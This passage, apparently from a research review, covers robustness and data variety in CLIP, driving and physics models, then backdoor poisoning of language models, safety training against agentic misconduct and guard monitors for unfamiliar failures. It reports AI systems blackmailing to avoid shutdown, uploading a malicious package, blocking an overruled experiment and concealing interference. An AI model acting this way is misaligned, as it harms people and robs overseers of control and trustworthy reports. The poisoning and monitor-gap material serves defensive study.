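Combining models instead of data did not change robustness. When Nguyen and colleagues trained one model on YFCC and another on LAION and averaged their outputs with equal weights, the combined model fell on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture. The same was true of six models, each trained on one of the six sources. Developers can therefore estimate how robust a mixture will be without training a new model on it, but the finding is not evidence that separately trained models compensate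 for each other's weaknesses under distribution shift.

Dilution is less serious than it sounds, because the mixture is being compared with the best source for each test, and that source differs from test to test. A developer who cannot predict which shift the system will meet may reasonably prefer a mixture that is never the worst. The extra images can also raise accuracy on both tests by moving the model along its line. Nguyen and colleagues advise trying each candidate source on several shifted test sets and taking more data from the better ones, since sampling at random from everything available did not produce a better dataset. Their models were small by CLIP's standards, though the lines have held across much larger differences in scale.

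### Taking the sketches out

None of this shows whether training on web images made CLIP better at recognising unfamiliar pictures or whether the training data simply included similar ones. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION contains near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04 per cent for ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised up to 69 per cent of the sketches that had near-duplicates there, and about 35 per cent of those with no close match.

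To remove this advantage, the team found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test sketch, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed about 8.3 million of 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the remainder classified 44.8 per cent of the sketches correctly, down from 50.2 per cent. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have classified about 14 per cent of the sketches correctly, so CLIP still led by around 30 points. The team took this as evidence that the scale and diversity of the data had led CLIP to learn more general features.

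But they had deleted only the closest matches. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could stay in the training set, and the team acknowledged that CLIP might be combining those with photographs of dogs. Another result also pointed towards coverage. When they discarded the three-quarters of LAION least like the six test sets, leaving 100 million images, CLIP performed about as well on the tests as before. The discarded images seem to have contributed very little, at least for these tests.

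Several of the same researchers later set out to remove all renditions from the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that at least 6.4 per cent of the images in a training set from the earlier experiment, more than ten million, were still renditions. They then assembled 57 million images that were almost certainly natural, trained CLIP on them from scratch, and tested it on the standard test sets after removing misplaced images.

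| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP recognised fewer than half as many renditions when its training data contained none. The loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would make up for it. This suggests that most of CLIP's apparent ability to cope with unfamiliar styles came from having seen those styles in training. The later study had the better design because it removed renditions as a whole, rather than only those closest to the test images.

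Coverage may not be the whole explanation. In a further experiment, models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over. The model trained on natural images also kept CLIP's full effective robustness on shifts among photographs, such as the odd angles in ObjectNet. It may have learned invariance to these shifts, or it may have seen similar images in training, since the web has many photographs from odd angles and these were not removed.

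### Training on one, two or three driving conditions

Simulators allow a cleaner test because researchers know which conditions are in the training data. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained driving systems in a simulator and varied the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users separately. One system learned from rural roads on dry summer days with cars. A second added rural nights, and a third added both rural nights and urban days. The table gives the percentage of successful driving in some of the test conditions, all in summer except the last.

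| Test condition | Rural day only | With rural night | With rural night and urban day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rural day | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Urban day | 60.6 | 70.1 | in training data |
| Urban day, with animals | 63.6 | not reported | 87.5 |
| Urban day, in rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Rural night, with animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Rural winter day, in snow | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

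Coverage cannot easily explain the rise from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent on urban days, because the added data showed neither cities nor daylight. Perhaps the night drives taught the system to rely less on brightness and more on the shape of the road, which would be a case of invariance. But the evidence is thin. Mallak and Maalouf tested each condition with 100 simulated drives of less than seven seconds each. Training on the night drives also lowered performance on urban days in rain, and even on rural nights with animals, where it fell by more than five points, which suggests that differences of this size may be partly chance.

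Adding urban days produced larger gains. Performance rose by about 24 points on urban days with animals and 12 on urban days in rain, each of which differs from the new training data in only one respect. It fell by a point or two on the original rural roads and by five points in snow, possibly because the model had more to fit with the same capacity.

Mallak and Maalouf also compared variety with quantity. They report that average success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 45.4 per cent with five recorded drives to 57.2 per cent with 14, but the five drives were from spring and the 14 from summer. Five summer drives gave 52.4 per cent, so the gain from quantity alone was under 5 points. A single autumn drive gave 51.5 per cent, more than the five spring drives.

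The choice of image features made a far bigger difference than either. The system that reached 57.2 per cent had learned its image features from the 14 drives alone. With features from large models pretrained on other images, success rose to between 84.0 and 88.5 per cent, although the best of these models took over two seconds to process each image. This is probably the study's strongest evidence for broad data. However, the pretraining images presumably included city streets and night scenes, so the CLIP experiments give reason to suspect that much of the gain came from coverage here too.

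### Richer mixtures of physical simulations

Variety can also come from changing the proportions of a dataset without enlarging it. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with models that forecast physical processes such as waves, fluid flows and chemical reactions. They built three training mixtures of equal size from the same three settings: slow changes from simple starting states, moderate changes from moderately complex ones, and fast changes from complex ones. One mixture favoured the simple setting, one the complex setting, and one was balanced. They trained five model designs in four versions each and tested them on 25 combinations of speed and complexity, most of which were absent from training.

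The richest mixture had a lower average error than the simplest one in every group of tests. In familiar settings, which the models had trained on, the error fell from 24.0 to 22.4 per cent of the size of the true state. At speeds outside the training range, it fell from 43.6 to 42.4 per cent. These are relative reductions of about 7 and 3 per cent, and the gap between the two groups, the largest in the tests, barely changed. Nearly all the improvement in familiar settings came from moving to the balanced mixture, which had an error of 22.5 per cent.

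Chu and colleagues also divide each model's error in a new setting by its error in familiar ones. With the richer mixture, the models became more accurate in both unfamiliar and familiar settings, but they improved more in the familiar ones, so the average ratio for unfamiliar speeds rose from 4.33 to 4.98. That rise can look like a loss of robustness, but the error itself matters more to someone who needs dependable forecasts.

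The gains also depended on where the extra data lay. The mixture that favoured complex settings had 9.5 per cent less error than the balanced mixture for fast changes from complex states, but about 8 per cent more in some of the slowest and simplest cases. The models improved near the added data and got worse near the data it displaced, as expected if accuracy depends on coverage. Developers who vary the situations in safety training also have to ask which improvements carry over to other situations.

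### A few bad documents among billions

The easiest way to get broad data is to collect it from sources that anyone can write to, such as web pages and public forums. Some of that data is wrong, and some may be poison, material planted to change how a model behaves. Poison can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An assistant with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test, because testers would have no reason to include the trigger.

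Adding more clean data did not dilute the poison enough to protect language models in experiments by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They pretrained 72 models with different amounts of harmless test poison, as described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not enough for any of them. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

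Adding clean data did almost nothing to prevent the backdoor. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of bad data, an attacker would have needed twenty times as many documents for the largest model. Clean text plausibly has little effect because it rarely contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against the backdoor. For the same reason, broad training data offers little protection against any rare falsehood that the rest of the data doesn't contradict. If several developers collect the same pages, their models may also share the fault.

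The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes the study as the largest of data poisoning to date. In the main pretraining experiments, however, the backdoor was only a nuisance that made the models produce gibberish. Anthropic says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. Attackers must also get their documents into the training set, and the backdoor must survive any later training. Defenders can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it.

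Bias that isn't hidden behind a trigger seems to behave differently. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that slanted contributions to public discussions made models more likely to prefer one answer to another. The effect grew with the share of slanted text. In the smallest model, the favoured answer won 55.3 per cent of comparisons with clean data, 58.3 per cent when 0.001 per cent of the text was slanted, and 73.9 per cent when 0.1 per cent was. Fine-tuning then removed more of the bias from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. The models are tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that good data can correct an open bias in a way it cannot correct a hidden one.

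### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make a model's behaviour worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect by themselves. Mixing the same examples with clean ones of a similar kind produced a backdoor. In one experiment the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. Models trained only on the poisoned examples never did so, but a model trained on those examples and enough clean data answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. In an experiment on broader misconduct, the rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

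Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with a particular kind of task, so the data do not show whether the behaviour is tied to the trigger or the task. Training tends to tie it to the task, the more prominent feature, so the behaviour doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule out the task as the explanation, leaving only the trigger.

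This is the same process that makes varied data useful in the hospital example, where including healthy patients on portable machines helps a model distinguish the machine from the illness. Such contrasts help a model find whatever actually predicts the outcome, which in poisoned data is the trigger. Unrelated clean data doesn't provide this contrast, and in these experiments it usually weakened the effect or left it unchanged.

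Earlier studies had found that clean data leaves poison unaffected, weakens it or confines it to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and poison they made themselves, and they did not test pretraining. With enough poisoned examples, one of their models learned the behaviour without any clean data. It is therefore unclear how often this would happen by accident or in a large model.

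The finding complicates the advice from Nguyen and colleagues to evaluate each source separately before mixing. This helps identify which sources improve accuracy on sketches, but a source that looks harmless in isolation can still implant a backdoor once it is combined with similar clean data. Developers also need to test models trained on the final mixture, but these tests will miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger or something close to it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify each example's source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing, but they have not yet tested this.

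## Varied safety training and behaviour in unforeseen situations

Developers cannot train an assistant on every situation it will meet. They can show it how to answer a question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, but they can't cover every pair of drugs, let alone everything that might happen once it sends emails and runs programs by itself. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over from the situations they choose to the ones they didn't foresee. In image models, most of the apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from having seen those styles in training. If safety training works the same way, an assistant will behave well only in situations close to those it trained on.

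Two teams tested this in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models to behave better when acting on their own. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe.

### Training on copies of the test

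In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. The models were working as agents, using tools such as email to carry out a task with little supervision. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that, because of this, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about rogue machines. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the script gave the AI a name other than Claude.

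The team first tried training on close copies of the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not act unethically. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on these responses reduced its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22 to 15 per cent.

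They then kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses. They gave the model extra instructions while it generated them, for example to acknowledge uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted these instructions before training. The model resisted temptation in both sets of responses, but in the new set it more often reasoned about its values while doing so. The best version of the instructions reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. The result was similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. With about 85 million tokens of such examples instead of about 30 million, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.

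### Advice about other people's dilemmas

A low score after training on near copies of a test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist at a power company wants automatic defences to act more often without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a threshold, asks why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout, and suggests ways to make human approval faster.

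Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice showed the least misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit, where training on copies of the test had not helped. Anthropic had seen the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such copies. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

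Most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers, so these results do not show that unfamiliar training situations are better than familiar ones. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude had rewritten it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. When the team skipped this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, barely below the original 22 per cent. Training on copies of the test with ordinary responses had given a lower rate, 15 per cent, although those copies contained about ten times as much text. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2 per cent, a change within the margin of error. The results do show that good reasoning can carry over from advising people to acting alone.

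The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. In the best case, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues believe the variety of formats, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, helped, but they did not test variety separately from content.

Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour may help because examples of such behaviour usually fit more than one motive. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two copies of a small Llama model. They trained the first on documents that explained certain preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, by a concern for affordability, and the second on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical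 statements of those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

The same method worked in tests of how AI agents behave. Training on documents that explain the intended values, followed by fine-tuning on simple chats, reduced misconduct from 68 to 5 per cent in the open model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B, also an open model. Fine-tuning on chats that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 per cent. With enough of those chats, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them.

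Li and colleagues also compared giving reasons for rules with broadening the rules' coverage. They took five rules of conduct and either explained the values behind them or split them into many narrower rules, keeping the two texts equally long. Both changes reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing a model from twisting its own rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure was 20 per cent with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the narrower rules and 2 per cent with the explanations.

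### Tools that nobody needs

In their experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of variety, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the setting of each request. They started from reinforcement learning on chats in which a user asks for something harmful. The topics were diverse, but most chats had a short system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model, given before the conversation) or none at all. The team kept the users' messages and added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that would make it acceptable to help. The tools were never useful for the task, and a person was always present in the conversation.

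Mixing these chats with the originals made scores on the misconduct tests improve faster during training. The team calls the gain small but significant. Better example answers cannot explain it, because the model produces its own answers in reinforcement learning. The additions might have helped by making the chats more like the tests, which also involve tools and detailed system prompts. However, the team changed the tools and the prompts together, and made the prompts both more complex and more varied, so it is unclear which change helped.

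In an assessment updated in September 2026, Anthropic reported a larger effect in a more capable model. The company was investigating cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had attacked real systems because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The company resumed training from a version of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning, using a broader set of exercises in good conduct. Some exercises of this type set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure.

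Anthropic then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 when the two versions diverged, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with broader training. But the broader training included more of these exercises as well as more varied ones, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from variety.

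### New scenarios after the old test

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such scores do not guarantee safety in situations their tests don't cover. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and with Anthropic's own training methods, so other developers may get different results. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

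Their warning about untested situations proved justified. Anthropic's audits before the release of Mythos 5 had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios to look for other gaps. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its managers have overruled it. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2 of 20. The Claude models told the team what they had done, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its interference in 11 of 20 runs.

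These rates are not estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But the results show that a model can get a perfect score on the blackmail test and still fail to respect its operators' decisions in other situations.

### Seven failures held back from training

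Commercial guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar misconduct because their developers have probably trained them on every kind that researchers know about. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guards on a narrow dataset of 85,164 conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe. They then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the dataset. They called the resulting benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

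In four of the seven failures, the whole conversation looks different from the training data. These are jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), lying about a tool that is missing or has failed, using tools secretly, and writing insecure code. In the other three, the user's message is ordinary and only the reply is unusual, because the assistant schemes, flatters the user extravagantly or tries to control the user's behaviour. Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the training data for these failures. It flagged under 1 per cent of the samples for most failures but 7.8 per cent for controlling replies. They attribute the higher figure mostly to mistakes by the checking model.

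A guard gives each conversation a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of familiar, harmless conversations, about 22 of 2,160, caused false alarms. They then measured recall, the share of bad conversations that the guard caught. A guard built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, had a recall of 90.8 per cent on bad conversations of the kind it had trained on, but an average of only 31.3 per cent across the seven unfamiliar kinds.

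### Is it variety or resemblance?

One remedy is to train guards on more kinds of failure. The team tested this by adding six of the seven kinds to the training data and measuring recall on the one left out. But recall could improve simply because one of the six resembled the seventh. For example, a guard trained on secret tool use caught 28.4 per cent of lies about missing or failed tools, while the original guard caught 0.6 per cent.

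Feng and colleagues therefore compared two ways of using the same six kinds of failure. In the "all-but-one" condition, a single guard trains on all six. In the "union" condition, six guards each train on one kind, and a conversation counts as caught if any guard flags it. If the left-out kind resembles one of the six, the guard trained on that one should catch it, so resemblance helps in both conditions. If the all-but-one guard catches more than the union, the difference should come from learning about several kinds together. The table gives the recall on each kind of failure when it was left out of training.

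| Failure left out of training | Original guard | Union of six guards | One guard, all six kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

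Combining the six kinds in one guard helped greatly with scheming and secret tool use. It made little difference to four of the others, and recall on jailbreaks was lower than for the union. The team repeated the experiment with six base models of different sizes. In all six, the all-but-one guard was better on scheming and worse on controlling replies, though in one case only 0.2 points worse. With the largest Gemma model, its recall on controlling replies was 81.5 per cent, compared with 84.7 per cent for a guard trained on none of the extra failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

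The comparison probably understates the value of variety. Each of the six guards in the union can wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless conversations, so together they can flag up to 6 per cent, while the all-but-one guard is limited to 1 per cent. But the all-but-one guard trains on more data in total, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

Most developers also care more about the size of an improvement than its cause. In the table, training on six extra kinds of failure raised average recall on the seventh from 31.3 to 51.8 per cent. Some of that gain came from the seventh kind's resemblance to the others, and a future failure may also resemble known ones. The danger is a failure unlike any of the known kinds, as insecure code seems to be here.

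### Five guards or two detectors of the unfamiliar

Feng and colleagues also tried to improve detection without adding new kinds of failure. One approach was to run an ensemble of five guards and use the highest score. They hoped the guards' scores would differ on unfamiliar conversations, so that at least one would be high. Researchers had already tried ensembles with reward models, which score another model's outputs.

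The alternative was to add detectors that test whether a conversation is unfamiliar rather than unsafe. One detector uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one it gave 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. The team fine-tuned a model on safe conversations and scored each new conversation by its average perplexity.

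The other detector looks at the guard's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. The team recorded these for safe training conversations and calculated their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The score for a new conversation with activations *h* is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

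The detector measures distance relative to normal variation. If two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a departure of 5 from the mean counts as 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The team added a multiple λ of the detector's score to the guard's score. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar misconduct, without using the seven held-out failures.

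The next table shows the results with Gemma 2 9B. The first column of figures gives the averages that Feng and colleagues report, which include the familiar misconduct as well as the seven unfamiliar kinds. The last column shows false alarms on 500 harmless conversations that the team machine-translated into Swahili.

| Monitor | Average recall, all eight kinds | Average recall, seven unfamiliar kinds | False alarms on Swahili |
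| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One guard | 38.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five guards | 37.1% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 45.7% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard. Its members' outputs were highly correlated, so the five guards behaved much like one. Taking the highest of the five scores also raises the scores of harmless conversations, so the threshold must be set higher. An ensemble built on another model, Qwen2.5 7B, did slightly better than a single guard, with an average recall of 33.5 per cent compared with 32.0 per cent.

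The detectors helped more, probably because they measure something different from the guard and so miss different conversations. Perplexity worked well on flattery, where many words are unusual. It did badly on lies about tools, where a few odd tokens barely change the average over a long conversation. Even with both detectors, the guard caught only 0.7 per cent of those lies and 0.6 per cent of insecure code. The advantage also depended on the threshold. When the team allowed false alarms on only 0.5 per cent of familiar harmless conversations, adding both detectors raised average recall by less than two points.

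Feng and colleagues emphasise that a small guard with detectors can match one 20 times its size. Among the Qwen models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors reached 36.7 per cent, while a guard with 32 billion parameters and no detectors reached 36.0 per cent. However, the smallest Gemma guard with both detectors did not match the largest Gemma guard alone, reaching 34.8 per cent compared with 40.4 per cent.

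Treating everything unfamiliar as suspicious can cause many false alarms. With both detectors, the system flagged 97.8 per cent of the harmless Swahili conversations, so a Swahili speaker asking about ibuprofen would almost certainly be flagged. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector reduced its false alarms from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent without lowering recall. That rate is still well above the 1 per cent for familiar conversations, and the team did not report the same test with both detectors together. Developers would also have to identify each harmless but unfamiliar group of users before they could correct for it. Perplexity alone may be a better compromise, since it provided more than half of the improvement in recall with about a ninth of the false alarms.

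### Comparing the two studies

Kutasov and colleagues call diverse training data crucial, while Feng and colleagues warn against depending on it. These conclusions are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues varied the setting around the same harmful requests, whereas Feng and colleagues varied the kind of misconduct. The misconduct rate of 3 per cent and the recall of 39 per cent cannot be compared directly, because training an assistant can prevent misconduct, whereas a guard can only detect it.

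The tests also differed in breadth. Kutasov and colleagues averaged results across three similar scenarios, each tempting an agent to do harm to achieve a goal. MOOD's seven kinds of failure have less in common, and variety helped a lot with scheming but not at all with controlling replies. An average over three related tests could easily hide differences like these. MOOD may also make unfamiliar failures look easier to catch than they are, because the base models had probably encountered many of the seven kinds in pretraining.

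One difference that may be more important than any of these is that MOOD's guards learned from conversations labelled only safe or unsafe, with no explanation of what was wrong. In the Claude experiments, training on examples of good conduct with little reasoning generalised poorly even to very similar scenarios. Feng and colleagues tried models that judged conversations against written principles, and the Gemma 2 9B version had an average recall of only 18.2 per cent. But they had not trained those models on safety data, and low scores for a few harmless conversations had forced a very strict threshold. Neither study tested whether a guard would recognise unfamiliar misconduct more often if its training examples explained why each conversation was unsafe.

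## Averaging separately trained networks

An ensemble of five guard models did no better than a single guard, but the same method has a much better record with image classifiers. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose one network design and a number of members *M*. The recommended default is five.
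2. Give each member different random starting weights.
3. Train each member separately on the whole training set, in a different random order, with a penalty such as cross-entropy that is lowest when the predicted probabilities are accurate.
4. For each new input, average the members' probabilities and treat disagreement between members as a sign of uncertainty.

Random starts are enough to make the members differ because training a neural network can produce many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. Bagging, which also gives each member a different sample of the data, made the results worse. It draws *N* examples with replacement from a set of *N*, so the chance of missing any particular example is (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or about 37 per cent when *N* is large. Each member therefore trains on only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually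 perform better with more data.

On ImageNet, a single network had an error rate of 22.2 per cent, an ensemble of five had 19.1 per cent and an ensemble of ten had 18.7 per cent. Going from one network to five reduced the error rate by 3.1 percentage points, and going from five to ten reduced it by only 0.4, as one would expect if the networks' errors are positively correlated.

### Cheaper substitutes

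Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, and about five times as much storage. One method that takes fewer resources uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. If the developer leaves dropout on after training, each pass through the network gives a slightly different prediction, and the developer can average several passes. This requires training and storing only one network, but ten passes still take ten times the computation of one.

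BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, saves storage by sharing most of the weights. Each layer has a single set of weights *w<sub>ij</sub>*, connecting input *i* to output *j*, and each member *k* has only a short list of multipliers for the inputs and another for the outputs. The member's own weights are then

$$w_{ij}^{(k)} = w_{ij}\, r_i^{(k)} s_j^{(k)}$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten separate members need 10 million weights. BatchEnsemble needs 1 million shared weights and 2,000 multipliers per member, or 1.02 million numbers for all ten.

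Sharing weights could also make the members too similar to be useful. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this in seven small prediction tasks, such as estimating house prices and forecasting electricity production. BatchEnsemble's uncertainty estimates were about as good as a deep ensemble's and better than those from dropout. For predicting income from census data, it needed 7,584 parameters instead of 46,100. But these networks were tiny, and Blørstad and colleagues note that Zamyatin and colleagues had just found BatchEnsemble clearly worse than deep ensembles on images. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that image networks leave the members too little room to differ because they already reuse the same weights across the whole picture, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain why Zamyatin and colleagues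 got the same result with a simpler kind of network.

### Splitting the uncertainty

The usual measure of how uncertain a prediction is, entropy, can be split into a part that comes from the individual members and a part that comes from their disagreement. The entropy of a set of probabilities *p* is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is zero when one answer has probability 1, and one bit when two answers have probability 0.5 each. To split the entropy of the average prediction *p̄*, replace the *p̄ᵢ* in front of the logarithm with the average of the members' probabilities, which gives one term for each member. Then write log *p̄ᵢ* as log *pᵢ* − log(*pᵢ*/*p̄ᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is that member's own probability. The result is

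$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_i p_{m,i}\log_2\frac{p_{m,i}}{\bar p_i}$$

The total uncertainty equals the average entropy of the members plus their disagreement, which measures how far each member's probabilities are from the average. The table shows three ensembles of two members, with entropies in bits.

| Members' probabilities | Average member entropy | Disagreement | Total |
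| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

The top two ensembles make the same average prediction, 50–50, for different reasons. Researchers often interpret the members' entropy as ambiguity in the input, such as an X-ray too blurred for anyone to read. They interpret disagreement as a gap in the members' knowledge, such as an X-ray from a kind of machine that none of them trained on. More training data could fill that gap, but it would not make the blurred X-ray readable. Splitting uncertainty this way cannot detect a mistake that all the members have learned. Both members of the last ensemble give 0.9 to the same answer, so their disagreement is zero even if that answer is wrong.

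### Calibration on distorted images

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether ensembles become less certain on unfamiliar inputs by training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. Any digit the networks chose would be wrong, so a good system should have had little confidence in its answers. The entropy of the average prediction rose as the ensemble grew, much faster than with dropout, which stayed highly confident about some letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

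Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made a larger comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. Besides ensembles of ten and dropout, they tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's probabilities with the temperature formula given earlier for language models. The developer picks the temperature that makes the probabilities fit best on familiar images held back from training. The table gives the expected calibration error across all the distorted versions. A quarter of the versions had errors above the upper quartile.

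| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

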